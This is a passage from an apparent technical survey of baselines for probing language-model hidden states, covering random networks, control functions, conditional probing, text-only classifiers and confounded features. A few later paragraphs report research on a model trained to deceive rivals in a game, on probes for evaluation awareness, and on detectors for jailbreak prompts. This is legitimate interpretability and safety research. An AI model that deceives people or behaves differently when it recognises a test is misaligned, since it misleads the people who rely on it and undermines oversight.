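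Voita and Titov also used a second code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly, and report that it agrees with the online code. Their results for coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, include an exception. On ELMo's second layer, the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the random one), but the second code is slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one). Researchers should therefore choose the statistic before they look at the null results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

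### Which weights to randomise

The place-name experiment and the ELMo comparison kept the trained word vectors, whereas full reinitialisation discards them. The choice changes the question:

| Comparison network | What stays trained | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Nothing | Does training raise the score at all? |
| All blocks random | Word embeddings | Do the trained layers do better than random layers on the same word vectors? |
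| One block random | Everything else | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| Earlier checkpoint | All weights, at an earlier stage | What did the rest of training add? |

Randomising a single block is the most local comparison, but a lower probe score doesn't show that the block helped represent the concept. The blocks above it now receive vectors unlike any in training, and may fail for that reason alone. Randomising a block above the layer that the probe reads can't change the score in these models, because information only flows upwards.

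In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) base their argument on a comparison with random transformer blocks. They study semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, and call role information "emergent" if it is in the pretrained transformer weights. This is a stronger claim than saying the information can be decoded, so they require the pretrained model to score higher than a random network of the same architecture. They trained four small GPT-style models, with 0.4 to 57 million transformer parameters, on Wikipedia text and had them mark the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence.

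The F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, was between 24.2% and 26.1% with random blocks. With frozen pretrained blocks, it rose from 36.4% for the smallest model to 44.7% for the largest. Each figure is an average over five random seeds. Five random networks cannot give a p-value below 1/6, but the gap is still convincing because it is at least 12 points and the standard deviations are below one point.

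In both conditions, training also adjusted the token embeddings, because the marker that separates the question from the sentence was new to the models. In the largest model, this adds more than 20 million adjustable parameters to what Griffiths and Musolesi call a linear probe. The random networks get the same extra parameters, so the gap between the conditions still reflects the pretrained blocks. But the absolute score of 44.7% doesn't measure what a linear probe could read from the unmodified model.

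Partly trained checkpoints show when a concept becomes decodable, as in He and colleagues' study of word categories. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses the same probing procedure on four datasets and reports that one kind of moral distinction becomes decodable 4,000 training steps before another. Only the dataset changes, so the probe's settings can't explain the difference.

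Using settings chosen on the finished model for every network can put the other networks at a disadvantage. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into the activations of the open model OLMo 3 and trains a probe to identify it from a later layer. It compares seven pretraining checkpoints with the released base model, using the injection layer and strength at which the released model itself most often named the right sentence. An earlier checkpoint might have done better with other settings. The procedure of Méloux and colleagues would select the settings separately for each network.

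Méloux and colleagues list partly trained checkpoints among the possible nulls for their p-value. Checkpoints from a single training run suit the p-value formula poorly because each develops from the one before. The formula requires networks that would be interchangeable with the trained one if the null hypothesis were true, such as checkpoints from the same step of many separate runs.

### Rotating the hidden states

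Another null on their list is a random rotation of the hidden states at the layer under study. It multiplies every h by the same random matrix Q, which preserves all lengths and angles. For a linear probe, this changes nothing. If w was the best weight vector before the rotation, Qw does the same job afterwards:

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

A penalty on the length of the weights makes no difference either, since Qw is as long as w. Every null result therefore equals the observed one, so p = 1 whatever the network has learned, and a random rotation cannot test whether a concept is linearly decodable.

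Randomly rotating h can test claims about individual coordinates. Suppose a researcher finds that one coordinate of h separates singular from plural. The rotation spreads that distinction over hundreds of coordinates, so the best single coordinate should then do much worse. If it does just as well, the original coordinate was no better than one from a random rotation. The same test works for probes limited to a few coordinates.

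Rotation also checks whether the way the probe was trained affects its score. Adam, a common optimiser, sets its step size separately for each coordinate, so a probe that stops training before it converges can depend on the choice of axes. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* trains its probes with Adam for a fixed 50 passes through the data. If rotation changed the scores of such probes by more than they vary between ordinary runs, part of the result would come from the optimiser.

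### Networks trained without a need for the concept

A random network differs from a trained one in everything that training changed. Ravichander and colleagues isolated one factor: whether encoding the concept could help the network perform its training task. From 392,702 training pairs for sentence inference, they selected three sets in which one property was constant: 102,452 pairs with singular subjects, 69,652 with main verbs in the past tense, and 43,178 with singular objects. For each set, they compared an encoder trained on it with one trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, and probed both on separate sentences in which the property varied.

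Four types of encoder and three properties gave twelve comparisons. The probes recovered the constant property with 72.4% to 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The encoders trained on constant data scored at most 2.6 points lower than their counterparts, and they scored higher in two comparisons. So an encoder could learn the task from past-tense sentences alone and still produce vectors that separate past from present.

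The pattern held when the encoders started from random word vectors. Accuracy on the constant data was then between 61.4% and 70.6%, never more than 1.9 points below the counterpart. The probe could not rely on memorising the target words, because none occurred in both its training and test sets. It may still have used other words, such as "were" as a sign of a plural subject.

The control was imperfect because the parser-based labels used to select the pairs matched the probing benchmark's labels in only 88% to 89% of cases, so some sentences in the "constant" sets probably had the other value. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. The sentences were strings of the letters a and b, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half the strings, so the c had no bearing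 on the answer. A probe of the encoder's vector still predicted well above chance whether the string contained a c.

They repeated this with encoders of 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed, but the probe was worse at detecting the c when the encoder was smaller. An encoder with spare capacity apparently retains information that the main task doesn't require.

The encoder trained on constant data and the random network complement each other as baselines. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a random encoder can't isolate the contribution of the training task. When two trained encoders score equally, training may still have contributed nothing, since an untrained encoder might have scored as well.

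Ravichander and colleagues expect their method to work for most text classification tasks with few possible answers. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose task is to predict the text itself. A corpus with only singular subjects would lack most of the contexts where "walk" is the right verb form, so the network would have to be tested on sentences unlike any in its training data. The probe could then score low because the network handles unfamiliar sentences badly, not because it encodes number only when prediction requires it.

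## Baselines that use a simpler representation

Researchers can train one probe on a trained network's hidden state and another on something simpler, such as the current word without its sentence, or how often each word appears in the text. Comparing the probes' scores shows what the hidden state adds to information that was available without the network's layers.

### Control functions and gain

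Pimentel and colleagues define this comparison through control functions. A control function takes the hidden state H and returns a simpler version of it, B. The ones they study recover the current word from H and return a fixed vector for that word, so "love" gets the same vector as a noun and as a verb. In practice, a researcher skips the first step and looks the word up in the text. The gain is the information that this simplification loses:

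gain = I(C; H) − I(C; B) = Ent(C | B) − Ent(C | H)

Pimentel and colleagues write the gain as I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), where T is the label, R is the hidden state and c is the control function. Because H determines B, the gain is never negative, and B adds no information about C once H is known. Therefore Ent(C | B, H) = Ent(C | H), and the gain equals the conditional mutual information I(C; H | B).

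To estimate the gain, they trained separate probes on H and B and subtracted one cross-entropy from the other. If we write D_H and D_B for the amounts by which the two cross-entropies exceed the true conditional entropies, then

estimated gain = gain + D_B − D_H

They applied this to a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. The vectors B came from fastText, which learns one vector per word from a large amount of text. For five of the languages, the table shows how many bits of uncertainty the probes left about a word's part of speech and dependency label. The dependency label names the word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on. Small discrepancies in the hundredths are due to rounding.

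| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Gain | Dependency label: BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the gain was always below 9% of the entropy of the tags. On dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven, and the largest gain was about 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that few words are ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes part of speech a poor test of how a network uses context.

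The negative gains must be estimation errors. In Turkish, apart from sampling error, the probe on BERT must have missed the true probabilities by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the errors to the finite training sets, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The gain was positive in Marathi, which had fewer than 3,000 training tokens, and negative in Finnish, which had more than 160,000. Using a single BERT model for all eleven languages but separate fastText vectors for each may also have contributed.

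Pimentel and colleagues also tried a baseline that gives each word type its own random vector and trains these vectors along with the probe. Each vector identifies its word exactly, so in theory this baseline holds at least as much information as fastText. In English, however, it left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, against 0.39 for fastText. At least 0.25 of the 0.64 bits must therefore be probe error, which arises because the probe has to learn every word from the labelled data. In Turkish, replacing fastText with this baseline changes the estimated gain from −0.13 to 0.52 bits. The estimates evidently depend heavily on how easily a probe can learn from each representation, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

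### Conditional probing

The gain equals the conditional information because the hidden state H determines the baseline B, but this equality may not hold for a probe that can't recover B from H. For example, a late layer may contain word identity in a form that a linear probe can't read. Subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden state's score then penalizes the hidden state for the probe's failure to read word identity, which the baseline already provides.

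*Conditional probing* solves this by giving the second probe both representations:

1. Train a probe on B, with zeros in the places where H would go.
2. Train a probe of the same design on B and H together.
3. Subtract the second probe's cross-entropy on held-out data from the first's.

The result estimates conditional usable information, which extends the usable information of Xu and colleagues to two inputs:

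I_V(H → C | B) = Ent_V(C | B) − Ent_V(C | B, H)

A small case shows the difference. Suppose a corpus has four kinds of token, all equally common, and each representation has a single coordinate:

| Token | B | H | B + H |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kitchen" (noun) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| "arrive" (verb) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "record" as a noun | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| "record" as a verb | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe on B classifies "kitchen" and "arrive" correctly and is at chance on "record", while a linear probe on H classifies "record" correctly and is at chance on the other two. Both have an accuracy of 75%, so subtracting one accuracy from the other gives zero. Subtracting cross-entropies also gives zero, because each probe leaves no uncertainty about half the tokens and 1 bit about the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. A linear probe on both coordinates can classify every token correctly by adding them,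 so the conditional usable information is 0.5 bits.

Hewitt gives a more extreme example, in which the hidden state encodes a word's part of speech only when it isn't the word's most common one. In a four-word sentence, accuracy is 75% with the baseline and 25% with the hidden state. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the hidden state's gives −50 points, while conditional probing gives +25.

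The conditional information exceeds the plain difference by Ent_V(C | H) − Ent_V(C | B, H), which is the information about the concept that the baseline adds to the hidden state. For the best probes in V, this amount is never negative, because a probe given both inputs can ignore B. The conditional information is therefore at least as large as the plain difference, and a hidden state that does no better than the baseline may still hold information that the baseline lacks.

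### Where part-of-speech information appears

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that ELMo's first layer did better than its second on parts of speech because word identity was easier to read from it. *Conditional probing* tested this with linear probes, using the network's own context-free word vectors as B. These are the results in bits:

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
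|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, the first layer's lead shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, and for the fine-grained tags it shrank from 0.04 to 0.01. The suspicion was therefore mostly right. The sentiment probe on the first layer did slightly worse with the word vectors than without them (0.17 against 0.18 bits). The best possible probe could have ignored the word vectors, so the drop must come from imperfect training or chance.

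The change was more striking in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 12 layers above its word vectors. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information that context contributes remains accessible much deeper into the network than subtraction suggests. Subtraction shows part-of-speech information declining in the later layers, as if the network were discarding grammar, but only the part already available in the word vectors declines. For dependency labels, conditioning reduced the differences between layers, and for named entities and sentiment it changed nothing.

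### Classifiers that see only the text

Much recent work uses a baseline that needs no language model. The usual version counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts (TF-IDF), and trains a logistic regression on the weighted counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares four inputs for detecting unsafe prompts: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. The classifier trained on character sequences performed best, so the paper uses it as the baseline.

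Baselines that use a simpler representation are much harder to beat than shuffled labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe assigned descriptions to one of ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. Accuracy was 10.6% with shuffled labels, 54.6% with TF-IDF, and 54.5% with a probe on the model's initial token embeddings. The probe therefore beat shuffled labels by 53 points, but the layers above the embeddings contributed only about nine.

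The words in a text are nearly enough to detect some concepts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) scores classifiers by how likely they are to rank a random positive example above a random negative one. TF-IDF scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak attempts, which tend to have a distinctive vocabulary. On sentiment it scored 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that uses hidden states. The paper attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", but its baseline included word pairs, so it could have learned that phrase. Negation across a longer distance is a better explanation. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for steps in a model's written reasoning beat text-only classifiers overall in three models. The probes did slightly worse at detecting the step of breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to mark with stock phrases.

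Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied text baselines to well-known published probes. He calls the baseline's score the floor and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling, and reports how far the probe gets from one to the other:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Counts of two- to four-character sequences in place names predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61. This supports the guess that name fragments explain the embeddings' high score in Méloux and colleagues' experiment. Probes on Llama 2 still closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on world and US places. Within New York City, the baseline scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter one. Borough names and street numbers could fully account for the probes' scores there.

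Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 0.94 to 0.98, while classifiers given only the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from this dataset whether the model represents them.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used four baselines to test whether a hidden state predicts that a model will answer a question correctly. The simplest used only the question's words, and the one with the most information also used the subject area and a difficulty category. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test sets. Its margin was larger for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, at 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Kazei also warns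 that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four, so even an uninformative hidden state would tend to score slightly higher.

### Tests on which surface cues fail

A stronger comparison uses test texts where wording learned in training no longer helps. Garg did this with probes for whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, a text classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, which left a probe almost no room to improve. When he trained the text classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, about the same as guessing (0.50). The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer.

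Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, wrote misleading cues into the test. They trained linear probes to predict three things about a request to an AI assistant before the model answers: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right. One baseline counted words and word pairs, another added character sequences, and a third used sentence embeddings from E5, a separate neural network that turns a text into a single vector.

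The test queries include 920 ordinary ones and 220 deceptive ones. One deceptive query says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking a live inventory, but the answer is already in the query.

| Test set | Probes on four models | Words and pairs | Plus characters | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
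| Ordinary | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| Deceptive | 58.2–62.3% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% |

On queries with misleading cues, the probes' lead over the best baseline grows from 6.5–8.8 points to 19.5–23.6 points. This is good evidence that the probes use more than the surface cues available to these baselines. But the probes' own scores fall by 30 to 34 points, so they must depend partly on the same cues, or on others that fail along with them. Part of the larger lead also comes from the test's design, since GPT-5 wrote the queries and Choo and colleagues kept only those in which a second model could identify a misleading cue. The lead therefore doesn't estimate how much the hidden state adds on ordinary requests.

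### How the choice of baseline and probe affects the answer

A text baseline can be weak because it had too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF score on toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. The text can also contain information that the baseline fails to extract. For example, He and colleagues found that probes on prompt tokens stayed near chance for subject number, even though a reader can see it in the text. The comparison therefore shows that the hidden state makes number easier to decode, not that the model added the information.

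Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting a series of baselines that each contain the previous one. For part of speech, the series might start with the current word, then add its neighbours, and finally add the order of the whole sentence. Beating the current-word baseline shows little about training, because the random layers that Voita and Titov put above ELMo's word vectors also beat it.

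The conditional gain also depends on how much gain was possible. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed for a quantity that depends on how much the studies' true effects differ. When he moved to noisier data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (in R²), and the most that any linear probe could have gained from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The share recovered stayed at about 95%, so the lower conditional gain is not evidence that the representation became worse.

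Conditional usable information still depends on the probe family. If B holds one of two random signs, H holds the other, and the concept depends on whether the signs agree, the conditional information is again 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with one hidden layer.

A baseline controls only for the information it contains. In the earlier example, the hidden state reflects only the number of the noun nearest the verb. If B is the vector of an adverb such as "quickly" just before the verb, conditional probing attributes all 0.53 bits to the hidden state, because the adverb carries no information about number. If the researcher adds the nearest noun's number to B, the result is zero.

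## Why correlated features make observed data misleading

The baselines so far change the labels, the network or the probe's input, but most of them use ordinary texts, in which features occur together. Reviews that praise the food tend to praise the service too, and a plural verb usually follows a plural noun. A confounder is a feature that occurs with the concept in this way, so a probe can use it instead of the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, and finds that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on such features.

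In the earlier example, a probe that read only the number of the nearest noun beat a baseline with labels shuffled across all sentences. A probe that reads a confounder also beats a random-network baseline if training made the confounder easier to decode, and it beats any text baseline that fails to extract the confounder. Conditional probing and restricted shuffling rule out only confounders that the researcher has thought of and can measure.

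### Two verbs

Guerner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented corpus in which only two verb forms occur. "Walk" makes up 30% of the verbs and is always plural, while "goes" makes up the other 70% and is always singular. The hidden state has two coordinates, one for the verb's number and one for its lemma, or dictionary form ("go" for "goes").

| | walks | walk | goes | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
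| Singular | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Plural | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Before anyone looks at the hidden state, the uncertainty about number is

Ent(C) = −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.52 + 0.36 = 0.88 bits

If we set the number coordinate to zero in every hidden state, we erase the right direction by construction, but the lemma coordinate still shows whether the verb is a form of "walk" or of "go". In this corpus, that determines the verb's number. The remaining uncertainty is zero, so the lemma coordinate alone holds 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 bits about number, and the erasure appears to have had no effect when judged by the observed information.

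An edit can bring the figure down to zero only by making the hidden states for "walk" and "goes" indistinguishable, which also deletes the lemma. Guerner and colleagues conclude that both coordinates would have to be deleted. However, if all the hidden states lie on two points, deleting only the slanted direction that joins them is enough, though the two verbs then can't be told apart from what remains either. In both cases, a search for the edit that minimises observed information misses the correct edit.

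The number coordinate also holds 0.88 bits, so the two coordinates add up to 1.76 bits, twice the original uncertainty. We therefore can't use observed information to measure how much each part of the hidden state contributes. The two coordinates vary together, even though they are separate directions, because the same preceding text determines both.

Most correlations are weaker than this one. Suppose the concept has two equally common values, and the other feature matches the concept in a fraction κ of the texts with each value. A probe on a component that carries only the other feature can then predict the concept with accuracy κ. The component holds 1 − H(κ) bits of information about the concept, where H is the binary entropy. This is 0 bits for κ = 0.5 and 0.28 bits for κ = 0.8.

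### When a probe uses a feature it does not need

Nobody should be surprised that a probe uses a confounder when this makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it can happen even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. They consider a network with a main task, such as predicting a person's profession, and a concept that correlates with it, such as gender. A feature is "concept-causal" if it changes when someone changes the concept's value in the text. They then assume conditions that ought to favour a clean probe, meaning one that uses only concept-causal features:

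1. The hidden state consists of separate coordinates: the concept-causal features h_c and the main-task features h_m.
2. A linear probe on h_c alone can classify every training text correctly.
3. Among the training texts closest to the boundary of the best clean probe, a linear function of h_m also separates the concept's values.

The third condition is their version of a spurious correlation. They also assume that the hidden states are centred on zero and that training maximises the margin, the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest text. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training continues indefinitely.) Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives h_m some weight.

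A small example shows why. Take two plural texts with coordinates (h_c, h_m) of (1, 0.5) and (3, −1), and two singular ones at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only h_c classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. If we turn its weight vector towards h_m by an angle θ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest plural text becomes

cos θ + 0.5 sin θ

For a small θ, the first term shrinks by about θ²/2 and the second grows by about θ/2, so a slight turn always increases the margin. The best angle is about 27°, where the margin is 1.12 and h_m has half as much weight as h_c. Accuracy is 100% before and after the turn. h_m points the wrong way on the two outer texts, but they are so far from the boundary that this doesn't matter.

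In this example, the sign of h_m matches the concept in only two of the four texts, so it doesn't predict the concept over the whole dataset. But the third condition concerns only texts near the boundary, so balancing how often two features occur together doesn't guarantee that a probe will ignore one of them. If h_c is a single coordinate, Kumar and colleagues show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a maximum-margin probe ignores h_m when the condition is violated. Their proof doesn't establish how large the weight on h_m is. The weight could be too small to matter, so the experiments are important.

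### Detecting a concept that is absent

One of their datasets was MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The main task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". Negation words are more common in contradictions. They also made synthetic texts, where the main task was to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the concept was the length of the text. By selecting examples, they could set κ, here the share of texts in which the main-task and concept labels agree, to any value from 0.5 up.

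They first trained RoBERTa to detect contradictions using only pairs without negation words. Negation could not help with this task, so they assumed the resulting hidden states contained no negation feature. Then they froze the network and trained a linear probe to detect negation in a mix of pairs with and without it. With κ at 0.5, the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as they raised κ, even though the network had not changed. They found the same pattern with the synthetic texts.

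Training a model on data in which a concept never varies doesn't by itself ensure that the model lacks the concept, as Ravichander and colleagues showed with their encoders. The probe's 50% accuracy at κ = 0.5 is better evidence that negation is absent, although it shows only that this linear probe couldn't detect it. That is enough for the argument, because the same kind of probe appeared to detect negation once it could use contradiction as a proxy.

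Correlation can also inflate a probe's accuracy when the hidden states do contain the concept. A probe in this setting was about 94.5% accurate at κ = 0.5, and its accuracy still rose as κ increased.

To measure how far a probe depends on the confounder, Kumar and colleagues look at the minority texts, in which the usual correlation is reversed, such as contradictions without a negation word. Their spuriousness score for a probe f is

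ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

where Acc* is the accuracy of a clean probe. They obtain the clean probe by training only on texts that share one main-task label, so that the main task can't help it. Suppose κ is 0.8, the concept is absent, and a probe uses only the main-task feature. It is right on every majority text and wrong on every minority text, which gives a respectable 80% overall. The clean probe can only guess, so it gets 50% of the minority texts right, and ψ = |1 − 0/0.5| = 1. A probe that does as well as the clean one on minority texts scores 0. In the experiments, the probes' spuriousness scores rose along with κ.

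The same score works for a main-task classifier if the two labels swap roles. Kumar and colleagues checked the score directly on the synthetic texts by changing a text's length and recording how much the classifier's prediction moved. The score's correlation with this movement was 0.83 at one noise level and 0.95 at another, although the reported p-values imply that each correlation was computed from only about six points. The larger limitation is that the score requires labels for both features, so it can't reveal a confounder that nobody suspected.

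### When the probe guides removal

Some methods use a probe to remove a concept from hidden states, and they inherit its mistakes. Null-space removal trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the direction of its weight vector from every hidden state, and repeats this with a new probe. In the four-text example, the first probe's weights are proportional to (2, 1). Deleting that direction changes the second coordinate from h_m to

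0.8 h_m − 0.4 h_c

A main-task classifier that used only h_m now also responds to the concept. For a text with h_m = 0.5 and h_c = 3, the classifier's input changes from 0.5 to −0.8, which reverses its answer. Kumar and colleagues proved that later deletions can't undo this mixing. Enough deletions can destroy all the information about the main task.

They tested this on main-task classifiers trained on data with only one value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the label. Removing it should not have affected these classifiers. The tests used MultiNLI, the synthetic texts and two sets of tweets, one with the author's gender as the concept and the other with race. On MultiNLI, main-task accuracy fell to the level of guessing for every κ above 0.5, and on the tweets it fell below 60%.

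On the synthetic texts, accuracy fell to the guessing level even at κ = 0.5, so correlation between the labels can't fully explain the drop there. The probe training may also have contributed. On the natural datasets, each probe made only one pass through the data before the next deletion, which may have favoured the most prominent features in the hidden states. After training on the main task, those are likely to be main-task features. Probes with more training might have done less damage.

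Stopping at the first drop in accuracy, a common precaution, did not solve the problem. At that stage, on the synthetic texts with κ = 0.8, a change in length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal. Retraining the classifier after each deletion helped somewhat, but the classifier still lost more than 20% of its accuracy when κ was above 0.8.

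These results also undermine the inference behind amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a concept from the hidden states and conclude that the model was using it if performance drops. Here, performance dropped in classifiers that were not using the concept.

Adversarial removal instead trains the probe to predict the concept while training the network to do its main task and make the probe fail. Kumar and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear case, that a network can keep using the concept while the probe scores exactly as it would on a clean network. In that case, the network's main-task margin is also larger than the clean network's, so training can favor keeping the concept. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show that removal worked. If κ is 0.8, the probe can reach 80% from main-task features alone, and it might score the same on a network that still encodes the concept.

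On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the main classifier's spuriousness score, but none of the strengths the researchers tried brought it to zero. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. When training started from a clean classifier, the score went up. The researchers conjecture that other probe-based removal methods fail in similar ways, but they tested only two.

### Data in which the features come apart

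More texts from the same source would not help in the two-verb corpus, because number and lemma are perfectly correlated in it. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and created it deliberately in a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe for one is identical to training it for the other. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposite.

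Jayabahu trained a truth probe on ally conversations with a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. The probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0. It scored 0.006 in rival conversations, but the truth was clearly still decodable, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same cases. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the truth from what the model said may not account for the whole improvement. That probe may also simply detect a copy of the bit from the prompt.

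Perfect aliasing does not always reverse a probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their probes, trained on allies, scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In all these cases, the training labels fitted both interpretations equally well, so only the rival conversations could show which one a probe had learned.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that prompt format confounds probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova added test items in conversational form and had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

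| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe evidently responds to the format. Rewriting the requests in a formal style without changing their structure had almost no effect, so tone is not the explanation. What the second probe learned is less clear. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, and the conversational test items were all opening lines from a single dialogue dataset. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset, in which case Devbunova removed one correlation but left another.

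Researchers can break a correlation by changing either the texts or the hidden states. Kumar and colleagues recommend counterfactual texts, which change the concept and keep the rest of the meaning. For the two verbs, this means giving the model texts that call for "walks" or "go". Guerner and colleagues instead keep the texts and recombine their hidden states to make the two components independent. For example, combining the number coordinate from a text that calls for "walk" with the lemma coordinate from one that calls for "goes" gives a hidden state that calls for "go", a form that never occurs in the corpus.

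## Baselines that change the input text

"The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" form a minimal pair, two texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. The first takes a singular verb and the second a plural one, but the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet" in both. The probe from the earlier example reads only that noun and scores 90% on ordinary sentences. It gives both texts in a minimal pair like this the same answer, so it scores 50% on such pairs.

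*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves the general rule that a predictor's accuracy can't exceed 50% if its inputs stay the same within each pair while the correct answer changes. In the experiments, a language model chose a path through a small symbolic world, and a probe tried to tell from the hidden states which of the unchosen paths would continue. In the first version, knowing the chosen path could reveal the answer by elimination. The second version used pairs of worlds in which the choice and the vectors for the two remaining candidates were identical. Accuracy was then 52.1%, consistent with guessing (p = 0.18). The prompts in each pair still differed in at least one rule, so even a high score would have ruled out only predictors that used just the fixed inputs.

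Pairs also need their own null distribution. Suppose a probe can't tell which text is plural but always gives the two texts opposite labels. It labels both texts correctly in half the pairs, whereas two independent guesses would both be right in only a quarter. Sion planned to compare the share of fully correct pairs with 25%, but dropped this threshold after finding the problem in simulations. The revised test compares accuracy on single worlds with 50% and treats each family of related worlds as one unit.

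### From pairs to a direction

The hidden states of a minimal pair also give an estimate of how the model encodes the concept. Write hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ for the hidden states of the two texts in pair i. The average difference over n pairs is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Subtraction removes much of what the two texts share, and averaging tends to remove side effects that differ from pair to pair. A side effect that accompanies the concept in every pair, such as an extra token in every plural text, stays in d.

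Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, applied this to 27 concepts, each with 4 to 228 word pairs, such as accept/accepts and actor/actress. They argue that, under certain assumptions about how concepts generate text, hidden states are approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts. If so, the difference vector for a concept should point the same way as the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect it. To test this, they scaled all the vectors to length 1 and took the dot product of each difference vector with each classifier's weights. In Llama 2 and Pythia, the dot products were near 1 where the concepts matched and much smaller elsewhere.

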